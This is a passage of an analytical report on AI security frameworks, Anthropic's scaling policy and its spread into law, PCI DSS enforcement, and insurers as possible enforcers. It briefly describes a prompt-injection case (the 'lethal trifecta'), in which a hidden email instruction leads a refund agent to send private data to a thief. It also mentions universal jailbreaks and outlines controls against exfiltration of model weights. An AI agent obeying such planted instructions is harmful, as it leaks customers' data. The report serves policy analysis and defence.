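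A survey that did ask about frameworks would need careful wording. Suppose a vendor asks 500 people who attended its webinars to select all the frameworks that guide their AI security programme, and 200 of them tick SAIF. Suppose also that 150 of those 200 have only read it or cited it in a policy, 45 have applied some of the controls, and 5 have had an outsider check their use of it. The vendor could announce that 40% of organisations use SAIF, although only 1% of those surveyed have had their use audited.

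Several things inflate the adoption figures in security vendors' surveys. People who attend a vendor's webinars care more about security than most, and they can claim to follow a framework just by ticking a box. The person answering is often responsible for the security programme and would rather not report that it follows no framework. The vendor has little reason to check the answer by asking for an auditor's name, since a high figure suggests to readers that their competitors are ahead and that they should buy something to catch up.

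Some sponsors benefit from unflattering answers. SANS sells training, so a finding that 60% of organisations lack skills helps its business. But bias mostly inflates the figures for audited use, because respondents can mistake a self-assessment or a vendor's product scan for an audit. It would be better to ask respondents which controls an outsider had tested in the past year, against which framework, and with what result.

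### Results on the five tests

| Test | Cisco's framework | AICM | OWASP Top 10 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ownership | No: Cisco owns it | Yes: CSA is a non-profit | Yes: OWASP is a non-profit | Yes: MITRE is a non-profit |
| Rivals' vote on the text | No | Unclear: a CSA working group writes it | Partly: practitioners vote on the ranking | No known vote: companies propose changes to MITRE |
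| Use beyond the author's customers | Unproven | Yes, on a small scale: several AI companies have submitted assessments | Unproven: many readers, but little evidence of what they do | Partly: other frameworks refer to it |
| Outside checking | No | Partly: the audit at Level 2 is for another standard | No | No |
| Requirement in contract or law | No known requirement | No known requirement | No known requirement | No known requirement |

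Companies' use of the AICM is easier to check than their use of SAIF or the CoSAI map, mainly because CSA built a registry in which named companies have to answer specific questions. Anthropic and Microsoft, which both compete with Google in AI, have answered CSA's questions, but there is no comparable record of either company assessing itself against Google's SAIF.

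## How Anthropic's security commitments spread to rivals and into law

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks from its own models. Part of the policy covers protecting the models' weights from theft. Within eight months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies with much the same structure, and by the end of 2025 that structure had appeared in a European code of practice and a California law. Anthropic never handed the policy over to a neutral organization, and no standards body led the process.

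### From a dangerous capability to a level of security

Anthropic describes the 2023 policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model developed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the model's weights. Each set of safeguards was an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the original pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The idea owed a good deal to ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR.

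Security matters here because a thief who has the weights can remove most of the other safeguards.

The threshold for chemical and biological weapons shows how the mechanism worked in practice.

1. Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
2. It tested each new model. From October 2024 the policy required a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold.
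3. If Anthropic couldn't make that case, it had to apply the ASL-3 standards for security and deployment.
4. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it released the model under ASL-3.

Anthropic said at the time that it had more than 100 security controls in place. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which works because the files are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A thief who can send out a gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes to copy them. At a megabyte per second, the same theft takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team far longer to notice. (These figures are invented.)

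ASL-3 was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not a government specifically targeting Anthropic.

### RAND's five levels

ASL is Anthropic's own term, so it is of little use for comparing companies. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, provides more general terms. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

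| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
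| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

RAND suggested measures for each level and concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, and would probably need help from the national security community.

The levels are defined by the attackers a developer aims to resist, so two developers can compare their aims even if they use different controls. But a developer that announces SL3 is only stating a goal, because RAND doesn't certify anyone and only a real attack by a cybercrime syndicate could conclusively test whether a company can resist one.

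### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind adapted the idea

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR counted 12 companies with such policies in 2025. All three leading developers tie security to what a model can do, but chose different levels of security. The table compares the 2025 versions of their policies.

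| | Anthropic (May) | OpenAI (April) | Google DeepMind (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Help that lets actors with modest resources cause severe harm |
| Security required | ASL-3 | OpenAI's own "High" standard | Roughly RAND SL2 |
| Strictest provision | ASL-4, meant to stop theft by states, for models that dramatically speed up AI research | No further development of "Critical" models until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Roughly RAND SL4, for models that can fully automate AI research |

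The companies set fairly similar thresholds for weapons, but their security standards differ markedly. Google DeepMind's SL2 should stop a lone professional attacker. Anthropic's ASL-3 was also meant to stop organised criminals, whom RAND places in its third level. OpenAI listed practices, such as layered defences and restricted access, without tying them to a RAND level.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took competitors into account. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. Anthropic took a similar position in 2026, so it may have borrowed from its rivals too.

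### Seoul, Brussels and Sacramento

Governments took up the structure in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained how they would stay below them. On security, they promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased weights. That wording came from voluntary commitments the White House obtained in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy. Anthropic therefore contributed the link between thresholds and safeguards to the Seoul text, rather than the promise to protect the weights.

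The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They must then take measures to meet that goal, such as encrypting the model weights, keeping a register of every device that stores them, and checking the backgrounds of staff who can access them.

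The March 2025 draft of the code called for at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, but the final text lets each company choose its own security level.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The code also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by staff or outsiders. They must also follow that framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million in penalties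 for a violation.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security. A developer may even lower its own level if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic supported the bill, which required large competitors to publish a framework, as Anthropic already did. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks", so it may not be the document that California enforces.

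### What Anthropic weakened

Anthropic keeps a public record of changes to the policy, and several of them reduced its security commitments.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dropped protection against distillation (training another model on a model's answers) and scaled attacks from ASL-2 | Models at that level had not reached dangerous thresholds |
| October 2024 | Replaced detailed ASL-3 measures with the results they should achieve | Safeguards could adapt as knowledge improved |
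| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 | Theft by the few employees capable of it would not add much risk |
| February 2026 | Turned the strictest security requirements into recommendations for the industry | One developer cannot make the whole industry safe |

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, called the October 2024 version a step backwards because it replaced specific thresholds and measures with general descriptions. Such descriptions, like SAIF's general advice, are hard for outsiders to check.

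The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before having to meet it. He also thought the excluded group might include any employee with access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so the change moved ASL-3 further from SL3.

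Anthropic defended the change by saying it was mainly concerned about large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. Jailbreaks may be more likely, but one thief can supply many people, as whoever posted LLaMA's download link on 4chan in 2023 did. A much larger model would be harder for most of those people to run, though.

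The February 2026 version made the largest change. Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have required at least ASL-4 security, which was supposed to stop theft by states. Anthropic now recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" to the whole industry but won't commit to reaching it alone. For models that reach that threshold, it plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. It still promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections.

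Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build defences and the others carry on, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances. This resembles the earlier example of two firms that each do better by leaving out a costly control. Model weights are valuable trade secrets, so a developer will pay for substantial protection anyway. Resisting an intelligence agency costs far more and slows down the researchers, and it achieves less if the agency can steal an equally capable model from a competitor.

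The argument fails if no competitor has an equally capable model, and Anthropic makes an exception for that situation. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match competitors' protections if all competitors near the same threshold have strong ones. Anthropic largely judges for itself whether either condition applies.

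Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the rewrite was understandable, but he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm. Anthropic's answer is to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Readers can see the danger growing, but the reports don't require the company to stop.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

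On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, have an independent outsider assess them, and have a board committee oversee the results.

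The controls concern what a model can do and whether it breaks into other systems. The detailed account in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) does not mention protecting model weights from theft. Some controls could serve both purposes, since limiting a model's network access also makes it harder for the model, or someone who has hijacked it, to send the weights out.

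The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim for its board committee to meet to review compliance.

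From what the White House has disclosed, the companies will write the minimum standards themselves. Its statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits "the signatories" to having the standards in place and names no outside author. The standards are described as "internal", which suggests that each of the six companies will write its own. They could still produce a common text, because they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force will now deal with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

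The order of the deadlines is odd because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply, then write those standards knowing who will check them. Faisal also points out that the December deadline is for hiring the auditor, and that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law.

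### What the others copied

Competitors and lawmakers copied the structure of Anthropic's policy, but not its thresholds or security levels. Under that structure, a developer identifies dangerous capabilities, decides what protection they require and publishes the result.

Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One builds defences against a foreign intelligence agency, and the other prepares only for a lone professional hacker. Both can comply with SB 53 if they describe their security accurately and maintain it. The EU code would make the second developer consider insiders and other non-state attackers too, but wouldn't require it to match the first developer's defences. A government that wanted the technology would steal it from the second developer because its defences are weaker.

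The work involved probably explains much of why written frameworks have spread more readily than strong security. A few employees can write a framework in a few months, whereas protecting model weights from theft by a state could require changing how an entire company works. Lawmakers also met less resistance because they required a document that the largest developers had already published.

| Test | Anthropic's policy | The structure that others copied |
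|---|---|---|
| Neutral ownership | No: Anthropic owns the text | Yes: anyone can use the idea, and public authorities control the EU and Californian texts |
| Rivals' vote on the text | No: Anthropic's board approves changes | No common vote: each company writes its own policy, though developers could comment on the EU code |
| Use beyond the author's customers | No: competitors have not adopted its thresholds or levels | Yes: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers |
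| Outside checking | Partly: an outsider reviews the main procedures about once a year | Partly: the accord's signatories are to hire auditors, but its reported terms don't cover the security of weights |
| Requirement in contract or law | No | Yes: SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it |

The annual review of Anthropic's policy covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company published its risk reports on time and never test whether anyone could steal its model weights.

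## Payment card security: a company rulebook that became compulsory

Businesses that take card payments have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which has 12 main requirements for protecting card data. Like Anthropic's policy, it grew out of one company's own rules, in this case Visa's. But Visa could fine businesses that ignored its rules or stop them taking its cards. The standard became compulsory through contracts, without a law.

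### Why the card brands merged their rules

Visa announced its Cardholder Information Security Program in 1999 and put it into effect in 2001, according to Worldpay. Its competitors followed with their own programmes. TaoSecurity's *Payment Card Industry Security Guidelines* (2005) lists four that merchants had to manage at once, from Visa, MasterCard, American Express and Discover.

In December 2004, Visa sent merchants a memo about a common security standard. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)?* (2012) explains that the card brands created the standard by aligning Visa's programmes with MasterCard's. In September 2006, Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese brand JCB founded the council to maintain the standard, and the council launched with version 1.1. Verizon notes that UnionPay has since joined.

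The main pressure for a shared standard came from merchants. *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2010) records a March 2009 hearing at which the council's general manager, Robert Russo, said retailers had been frustrated that the brands didn't all recognise the same security work. A shop usually handles every brand's cards on the same systems, so separate rulebooks added paperwork without making one brand's cards safer than another's.

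The brands also gave up little by adopting a shared text, since each kept its own compliance programme and penalties. Merchants could comment through the council's consultations. By 2009 more than 500 organisations were taking part, and they elected two thirds of a 21-member board of advisers. But Michael Jones, the chief information officer of the craft chain Michaels, told the hearing that the card companies and banks still held all the power over the final rules.

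### From the card brand to the shop

The council can't fine anyone. Enforcement runs through a chain of contracts.

1. **The card brand** makes compliance a condition of using its network. Visa's *PCI DSS compliance* applies the requirement to every bank, merchant and service provider that stores, processes or transmits Visa cardholder data.
2. **The acquiring bank**, which collects card payments on a merchant's behalf, writes the requirement into its contract with the merchant.
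3. **The merchant** puts the controls in place and confirms every year that it complies.
4. **The assessor** checks larger merchants. The council trains and approves assessors, and the merchant hires one. Smaller merchants may assess themselves.
5. **The penalty** for failing can be a fine, which the brand normally charges to the bank and the bank passes on. The brand can also exclude the merchant, and ATM Marketplace's *Retailers to FTC* (2016) describes the threat to banks and merchants as "banishment".

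Visa also used rewards. It offered $20 million in incentive payments to the largest US merchants, and by March 2009 about 90% of large US merchants had shown they complied. It published a list of the payment processing companies that had passed, and about 80% of US service providers passed.

The committee put the cost of compliance for the largest merchants at up to $18 million a year, and Jones counted more than 220 detailed requirements under the 12 main ones. He said Michaels paid because a retailer like it could not survive without accepting Visa.

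### A breach at a garden centre

Suppose a thief gets into the checkout system of a chain of garden centres and copies 100,000 card numbers. Customers start reporting purchases they didn't make. The card brand looks for a shop the affected customers have in common, identifies the chain and tells it to investigate.

This kind of investigation can point to the wrong company. A card company once told a retailer where Jones worked that thieves had taken its data. The staff searched for a week, until a bank processor announced that it had lost more than 40 million card numbers. The processor was the more likely source of the stolen data.

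At the garden centres, though, the investigators find the thief's software and learn that nobody had installed a security update. The chain was therefore out of compliance. The costs below are invented.

| Cost of the breach | Amount | Who bears it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing 100,000 cards at $5 each | $500,000 | The banks that issued the cards |
| Fraud of $300 on each of 2,000 cards | $600,000 | The banks that issued the cards |
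| Investigation and lost sales | $500,000 | The garden centres |

Suppose the missing controls would have cost $80,000 a year and reduced the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 4%. If the chain pays only its own losses, the controls save it an average of $30,000 a year (6% of $500,000), which is less than they cost. If the brand makes it repay the banks too, the controls save it an average of $96,000 a year (6% of $1.6 million) and are worth buying. Even before the brand imposes a fine, the contract's repayment requirement supplies the penalty missing from the earlier example of two firms and a costly list of controls.

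In practice, banks may recover less than this. Joseph Majka, Visa's head of fraud control, told the hearing that Visa's programmes help banks recoup "some of their losses". After breaches at two payment processors, Heartland and RBS WorldPay, Visa removed both from its list of compliant companies until they could pass an assessment again.

A certificate doesn't prove that a system is secure. The grocery chain Hannaford received its PCI certificate on 28 February 2008, one day after learning that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network.

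### How many companies stay compliant

Verizon, which sells assessments, tracks how many organisations meet every requirement at an interim assessment, before their formal annual one. Most failed at first, with failure rates of 92.5%, 88.9% and 80% in Verizon's 2013, 2014 and 2015 reports, according to Digital Transactions. The later figures come from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*.

| Year | Organisations that met every requirement | Average share of controls missing |
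|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Nearly all of these organisations had passed an earlier assessment, so many had let controls lapse. Most of the lapses were small. An organisation counts as non-compliant if it misses a single control, and in 2023 the average organisation had more than 95% of its controls in place. Regular security testing was the weakest area, with only 47.6% of organisations fully meeting that requirement.

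Verizon attributes part of the 2023 drop to preparations for version 4.0 of the standard. The sample also seems to have been small. The percentages in Verizon's summary for that year are all consistent with a group of 63 organisations, nine of them fully compliant. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reported about 400 new assessments a year in 2018. A sample of 63 would have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way, and Verizon's clients may not be typical.

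These figures weaken a common defence of the standard. Russo told Congress that the council had never found a breached company that was fully compliant when the breach happened. But if about nine in ten companies fail an interim check, as in the earliest figures, about nine in ten breached companies would be non-compliant even if the standard prevented nothing. Investigators also look much harder for gaps after a breach than assessors do before one. Jones thought card data was safer than before the standard, but would probably have become safer without it.

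### The merchants' complaint

David Hogan of the National Retail Federation, a trade association, called the standard "a tool to shift risk off the banks and credit cards' balance sheets". He argued that merchants were paying to protect data they didn't want. Retailers kept card numbers so they could find the receipt if a customer disputed a purchase and the bank demanded proof of the sale. In 2007 the federation proposed that merchants should no longer have to store card numbers. Jones added that Michaels had spent three years asking its bank to accept card numbers in encrypted form, and the bank still wouldn't.

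The card companies could also have made stolen numbers less useful. British banks moved to cards with a chip and a PIN, a change no single shop could have made. The committee cited a fall in losses on transactions from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. Criminals then used copies of British cards in countries without the technology, so the change worked best where everyone adopted it.

In June 2009, the PCI Security Standards Council (2009) replied to the federation and six other trade groups. Russo wrote that merchants could already comment twice on each revision and help elect the advisers. He added that no participating organisation had recommended end-to-end encryption during the 2007 consultation. Replacing stored card numbers with authorisation codes would mean changing the payment system itself, which he considered "entirely outside of the Council's purview".

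The dispute continued in 2016, when the federation wrote to the Federal Trade Commission asking it to investigate the council, arguing that the council met none of the US government's principles for voluntary standards bodies (Fortune, 2016). Out-Law's *US retailers challenge how payment card data security standards are set* quotes the federation's objection that the rules are "not voluntary", because businesses can't refuse to take cards. The federation also attacked an October 2015 change that made merchants liable for some card fraud, according to The Green Sheet. The council dismissed the letter's claims as "unfounded assertions", Retail Dive reported.

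Moving costs onto merchants can be reasonable, since it made the controls worth buying in the garden centre example. But when merchants pay for a weakness that only the bank or the card brand can fix, the bank or brand has less reason to fix it. The council's reply addressed the merchants' chance to comment but left this objection largely unanswered. The same problem could arise with AI. If contracts made an online shop pay for every successful prompt injection against its refund agent, the shop would have a good reason to cap refunds, but the model's maker would have less reason to train the model to resist the attacks.

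### Results on the five tests

| Test | PCI DSS |
|---|---|
| Neutral ownership | Partly: no single company owns the text, but the card brands control the council |
| Rivals' vote on the text | Yes for the card brands; merchants can only comment and advise |
| Use beyond the author's customers | Yes: Visa's competitors require it too |
| Outside checking | Partly: assessors check larger merchants, and many smaller ones check themselves |
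| Requirement in contract or law | Yes: contracts, backed by fines and exclusion |

The card brands that vote on the rules mostly impose them on other companies, whereas CoSAI's sponsors would be voting on requirements for their own products. The sponsors therefore have more reason to keep the requirements lenient.

### Two studies of voluntary programmes

The card brands introduced checks and penalties together, so the history of PCI DSS can't show how much the checks matter. Two studies of environmental programmes offer some evidence.

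The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after accidents such as the deadly leak at Bhopal in India had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and reported their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association didn't require outside checks and hadn't expelled anyone for falling short.

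In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used US government data from 1987 to 1996 on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of business. They counted a facility as dirtier than its peers if it emitted more than predicted.

Firms with dirtier facilities were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made them improve faster. They suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell good firms from bad ones when all have signed the same code. By 2002 the industry had added a compulsory security programme with outside verification to Responsible Care, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002).

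By contrast, facilities certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, submit to outside audits, although a firm may declare its own compliance without a certificate. Setting up the management system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a 2005 study by Potoski and Prakash, covered about 3,700 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act and compared how long certified and uncertified ones spent in breach of government rules. It estimated that certification improved compliance, after accounting for past compliance and the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to join.

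The studies suggest that a voluntary programme is more likely to change behaviour when outsiders check it, but they don't prove that the checks are the cause. ISO 14001 also had a well-known name and a demanding management system, and Potoski and Prakash only conjecture that audits had an effect. One study measured toxic emissions, while the other measured compliance with the law. Responsible Care lacked both checks and penalties, so its record doesn't separate their effects.

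These results may not carry over to security, because chemical plants had to report their emissions, whereas a company may not know that someone has copied its data. Researchers could test this more directly by auditing a random half of the firms that follow the same AI security framework, then attacking all the firms, with their permission, to see whether the audited ones are better defended.

### Who could enforce an AI security framework

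The card brands had three advantages as enforcers, and no organisation has all three in AI. Merchants couldn't do without the brands, fraud reports helped the brands find breaches, and the banks in their networks lost money when a shop was careless.

**Cloud platforms** come closest to having the card brands' power to impose rules, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft could make a list of controls a condition of running AI on their computers. But a platform with strict rules could lose customers to a lenient one, and it loses little if a customer's agent pays a false refund. There would also be less pressure to merge the rules, because a shop takes several brands of card, while a firm that uses one cloud would have to follow only that cloud's list. If Google required SAIF, the framework would be compulsory only for Google's own customers.

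Large buyers have more at stake, because a bank that buys an unsafe agent may lose its own money. It can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier passes an audit. However, if every buyer writes its own security requirements, suppliers will face overlapping lists, as merchants did before 2004. Several banks have already cooperated on MITRE ATLAS, but agreeing to accept the same audit would be harder.

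Governments can act as buyers and pass laws. The US government made zero trust compulsory for its civilian agencies, and it could do the same with NIST's planned AI overlays. A purchasing rule could also set a consequence for failing an audit. The White House Accord requires auditors but has not set such a consequence. But governments have tended to choose texts from their own agencies or standards bodies, so this route favours NIST or ETSI over Google.

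Insurers pay when things go wrong, so they have a reason to ask for controls. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 possible pairs.

| Position | Pairs | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer says it covers the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Cover is unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
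| The insurer excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |

Leung and colleagues used public materials, including advertising, and treat the 52.7% as an upper limit. The figure also does not measure the share of claims that insurers would pay.

At least one insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, already offers $50 million of liability cover tied to an audit against AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents. Leung and colleagues also report that insurers use OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS as evidence when assessing customers, but they don't name SAIF among these catalogues. Google Cloud's programme with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re added AI cover in May 2025, though its public materials don't name the individual threats covered.

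The online shop's refund agent can see private orders, read emails from strangers and send messages out. Security specialists call this combination the "lethal trifecta" because a hidden instruction in an email can make the agent send private data to a thief. None of the insurance products in the study expressly covers or excludes the trifecta. Leung and colleagues argue that insurers should examine how a customer has set up its agents before offering cover, much as a card brand requires a shop to secure its checkout system. For instance, an insurer could require the shop to stop its agent from sending messages to new addresses.

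For now, insurers know too little about AI losses to choose controls with much confidence. A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 reported incidents. Seven insurance products covered the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type. Insurers also risk thousands of customers claiming at once if one widely used model fails.

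A firm can avoid an insurer's demands by going without insurance, unless its customers require it to be insured. A bank, for example, could require its AI suppliers to carry insurance, and the insurer could then require an audit. The supplier would be in much the same position as a shop under PCI DSS, because its contract with the bank would force it to meet a standard that someone else wrote.

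## Which controls get into a framework, and whose interests decide

Retailers complained that the card brands made them pay for weaknesses that only banks could fix. Companies that write AI security frameworks also choose which controls to include and who should carry them out. Their frameworks mostly contain the same measures for a firm to take inside its own systems, but much less about measures that would give customers, auditors or the public more information. Commercial interests explain part of this pattern, but some omissions have more innocent causes.

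### Ten controls in five texts

In the table, "required" means that a firm must take the measure to comply with the text, even if following the text is voluntary. "Advised" means that the measure is only recommended. The entries for SAIF and EN 304 223 come from Google's list of controls and ETSI's full text. Those for ISO/IEC 27090, the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix and the SAFE draft on incident reporting come from published summaries and lists of titles, so "not listed" in those columns is weaker evidence that a control is missing than "absent" is.

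| Control | SAIF | ISO/IEC 27090 | EN 304 223 | CSA matrix | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filtering | Advised | Advised | Required for inputs | Advised | Not listed |
| Signed models | Advised, as integrity protection | Not listed | Required, as published hashes | Advised, as model integrity | Not listed |
| Protection of weights | Advised | Advised | Required if the weights could be confidential | Not listed | Not listed |
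| Insider threats | Advised | Largely left out | Partly: limits on access | Partly: staffing controls | Not listed |
| Reporting incidents to outsiders | Absent | Not listed | Partly: help for affected users advised | Advised | Required |
| Disclosure of training data | Absent | Not listed | Advised | Not listed | Not listed |
| Outside audit | Absent | Not listed | Advised, as independent testing | Advised | Not listed |
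| Liability | Absent | Not listed | Absent | Not listed | Not listed |
| Customers' right to inspect | Absent | Not listed | Absent | Not listed | Not listed |
| Secure retirement | Absent | Not listed | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

The CSA matrix's entry on outside audit is based on a control called "Independent Assessments", listed in Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*. The entry on incident reporting is based on Open Security Architecture's mapping of NIST's general incident reporting control to six of the matrix's own entries. These come from a slightly earlier version of the matrix, which had 243 control objectives instead of the current 247.

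A required control can still be weak or vague. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they release. An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace its hash, but would need the publisher's key to forge a signature. For confidential weights, ETSI requires "proportionate protections", which doesn't specify whether a developer should prepare for a lone hacker or an intelligence agency.

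SAIF includes the first four controls and omits the other six. A firm can carry out the first four without telling outsiders, but five of the other six would give an outsider information, access or a legal claim. The exception is secure retirement, which means properly deleting a model's data and settings when a firm stops using the model. ETSI covers secure retirement in two short provisions, and Google has no obvious commercial reason to leave it out.

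Neither SAIF nor ETSI's standard covers liability. This is unsurprising, because a technical document can't determine who pays for a loss unless a contract or law refers to it.

### Controls that the author sells

Google sells tools for much of what SAIF recommends. The guide to applying SAIF in Google Cloud, by Tom Curry and Devon Beanish, goes through all 24 controls and separates what Google already does from what the customer should consider. For every control, the customer's part includes at least one Google product or resource. The online shop with the refund agent could use Model Armor to screen customers' emails and Apigee to limit the number of requests. It could also hire Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, to attack the agent in a test.

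This match doesn't show that Google chose the controls to suit its products. Other bodies also recommend checking inputs and protecting weights, and security companies build products for well-known risks. Some of Google's products have no matching control. The guide describes ways for customers to keep their data in a chosen region and manage their own encryption keys, but none of SAIF's 24 control descriptions mentions either. SAIF defines red teaming as "self-driven" attacks, although a call for independent testers might have brought Mandiant more work. Model Armor also works with other companies' models.

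The guide still gives Google an advantage. Its detailed instructions are for Google's cloud, so a security team may find it easier to buy the suggested product than to look for an equivalent elsewhere.

CSA's interest in its own text is easier to see, because it recommends independent assessments and also runs a programme that recognises them. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) described the assessment and audit materials in the latest release as at least as important as the extra controls. But independent assessment is also the control customers most need in order to trust a supplier's claims, so their interests and CSA's largely coincide.

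NVIDIA's case for open models is more contentious. The Open Secure AI Alliance calls open models, weights and harnesses "foundational to secure AI", and companies that run such models buy NVIDIA's chips. The secure agent in the alliance's diagram also relies on a layer of hardware identity, isolation and protected keys, which chipmakers can supply.

Red Hat, which sells open-source software and helped draft SAFE, makes a similar argument from a single incident. It says the vulnerability came from proprietary models, while open-weight models were critical to resolving the problem. That is a good reason for defenders to have an open model available, but it doesn't show that open models are safer overall, because attackers can use them too.

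Some evidence goes against a purely commercial reading. The alliance says open models extend competition to chips and services, which could hurt NVIDIA as well as help it. The Linux Foundation says SAFE's processes would apply equally to open and proprietary systems. So far, the preference for open models appears in the alliance's advocacy but not in its draft rules.

### One filter in the Shared Responsibility Framework

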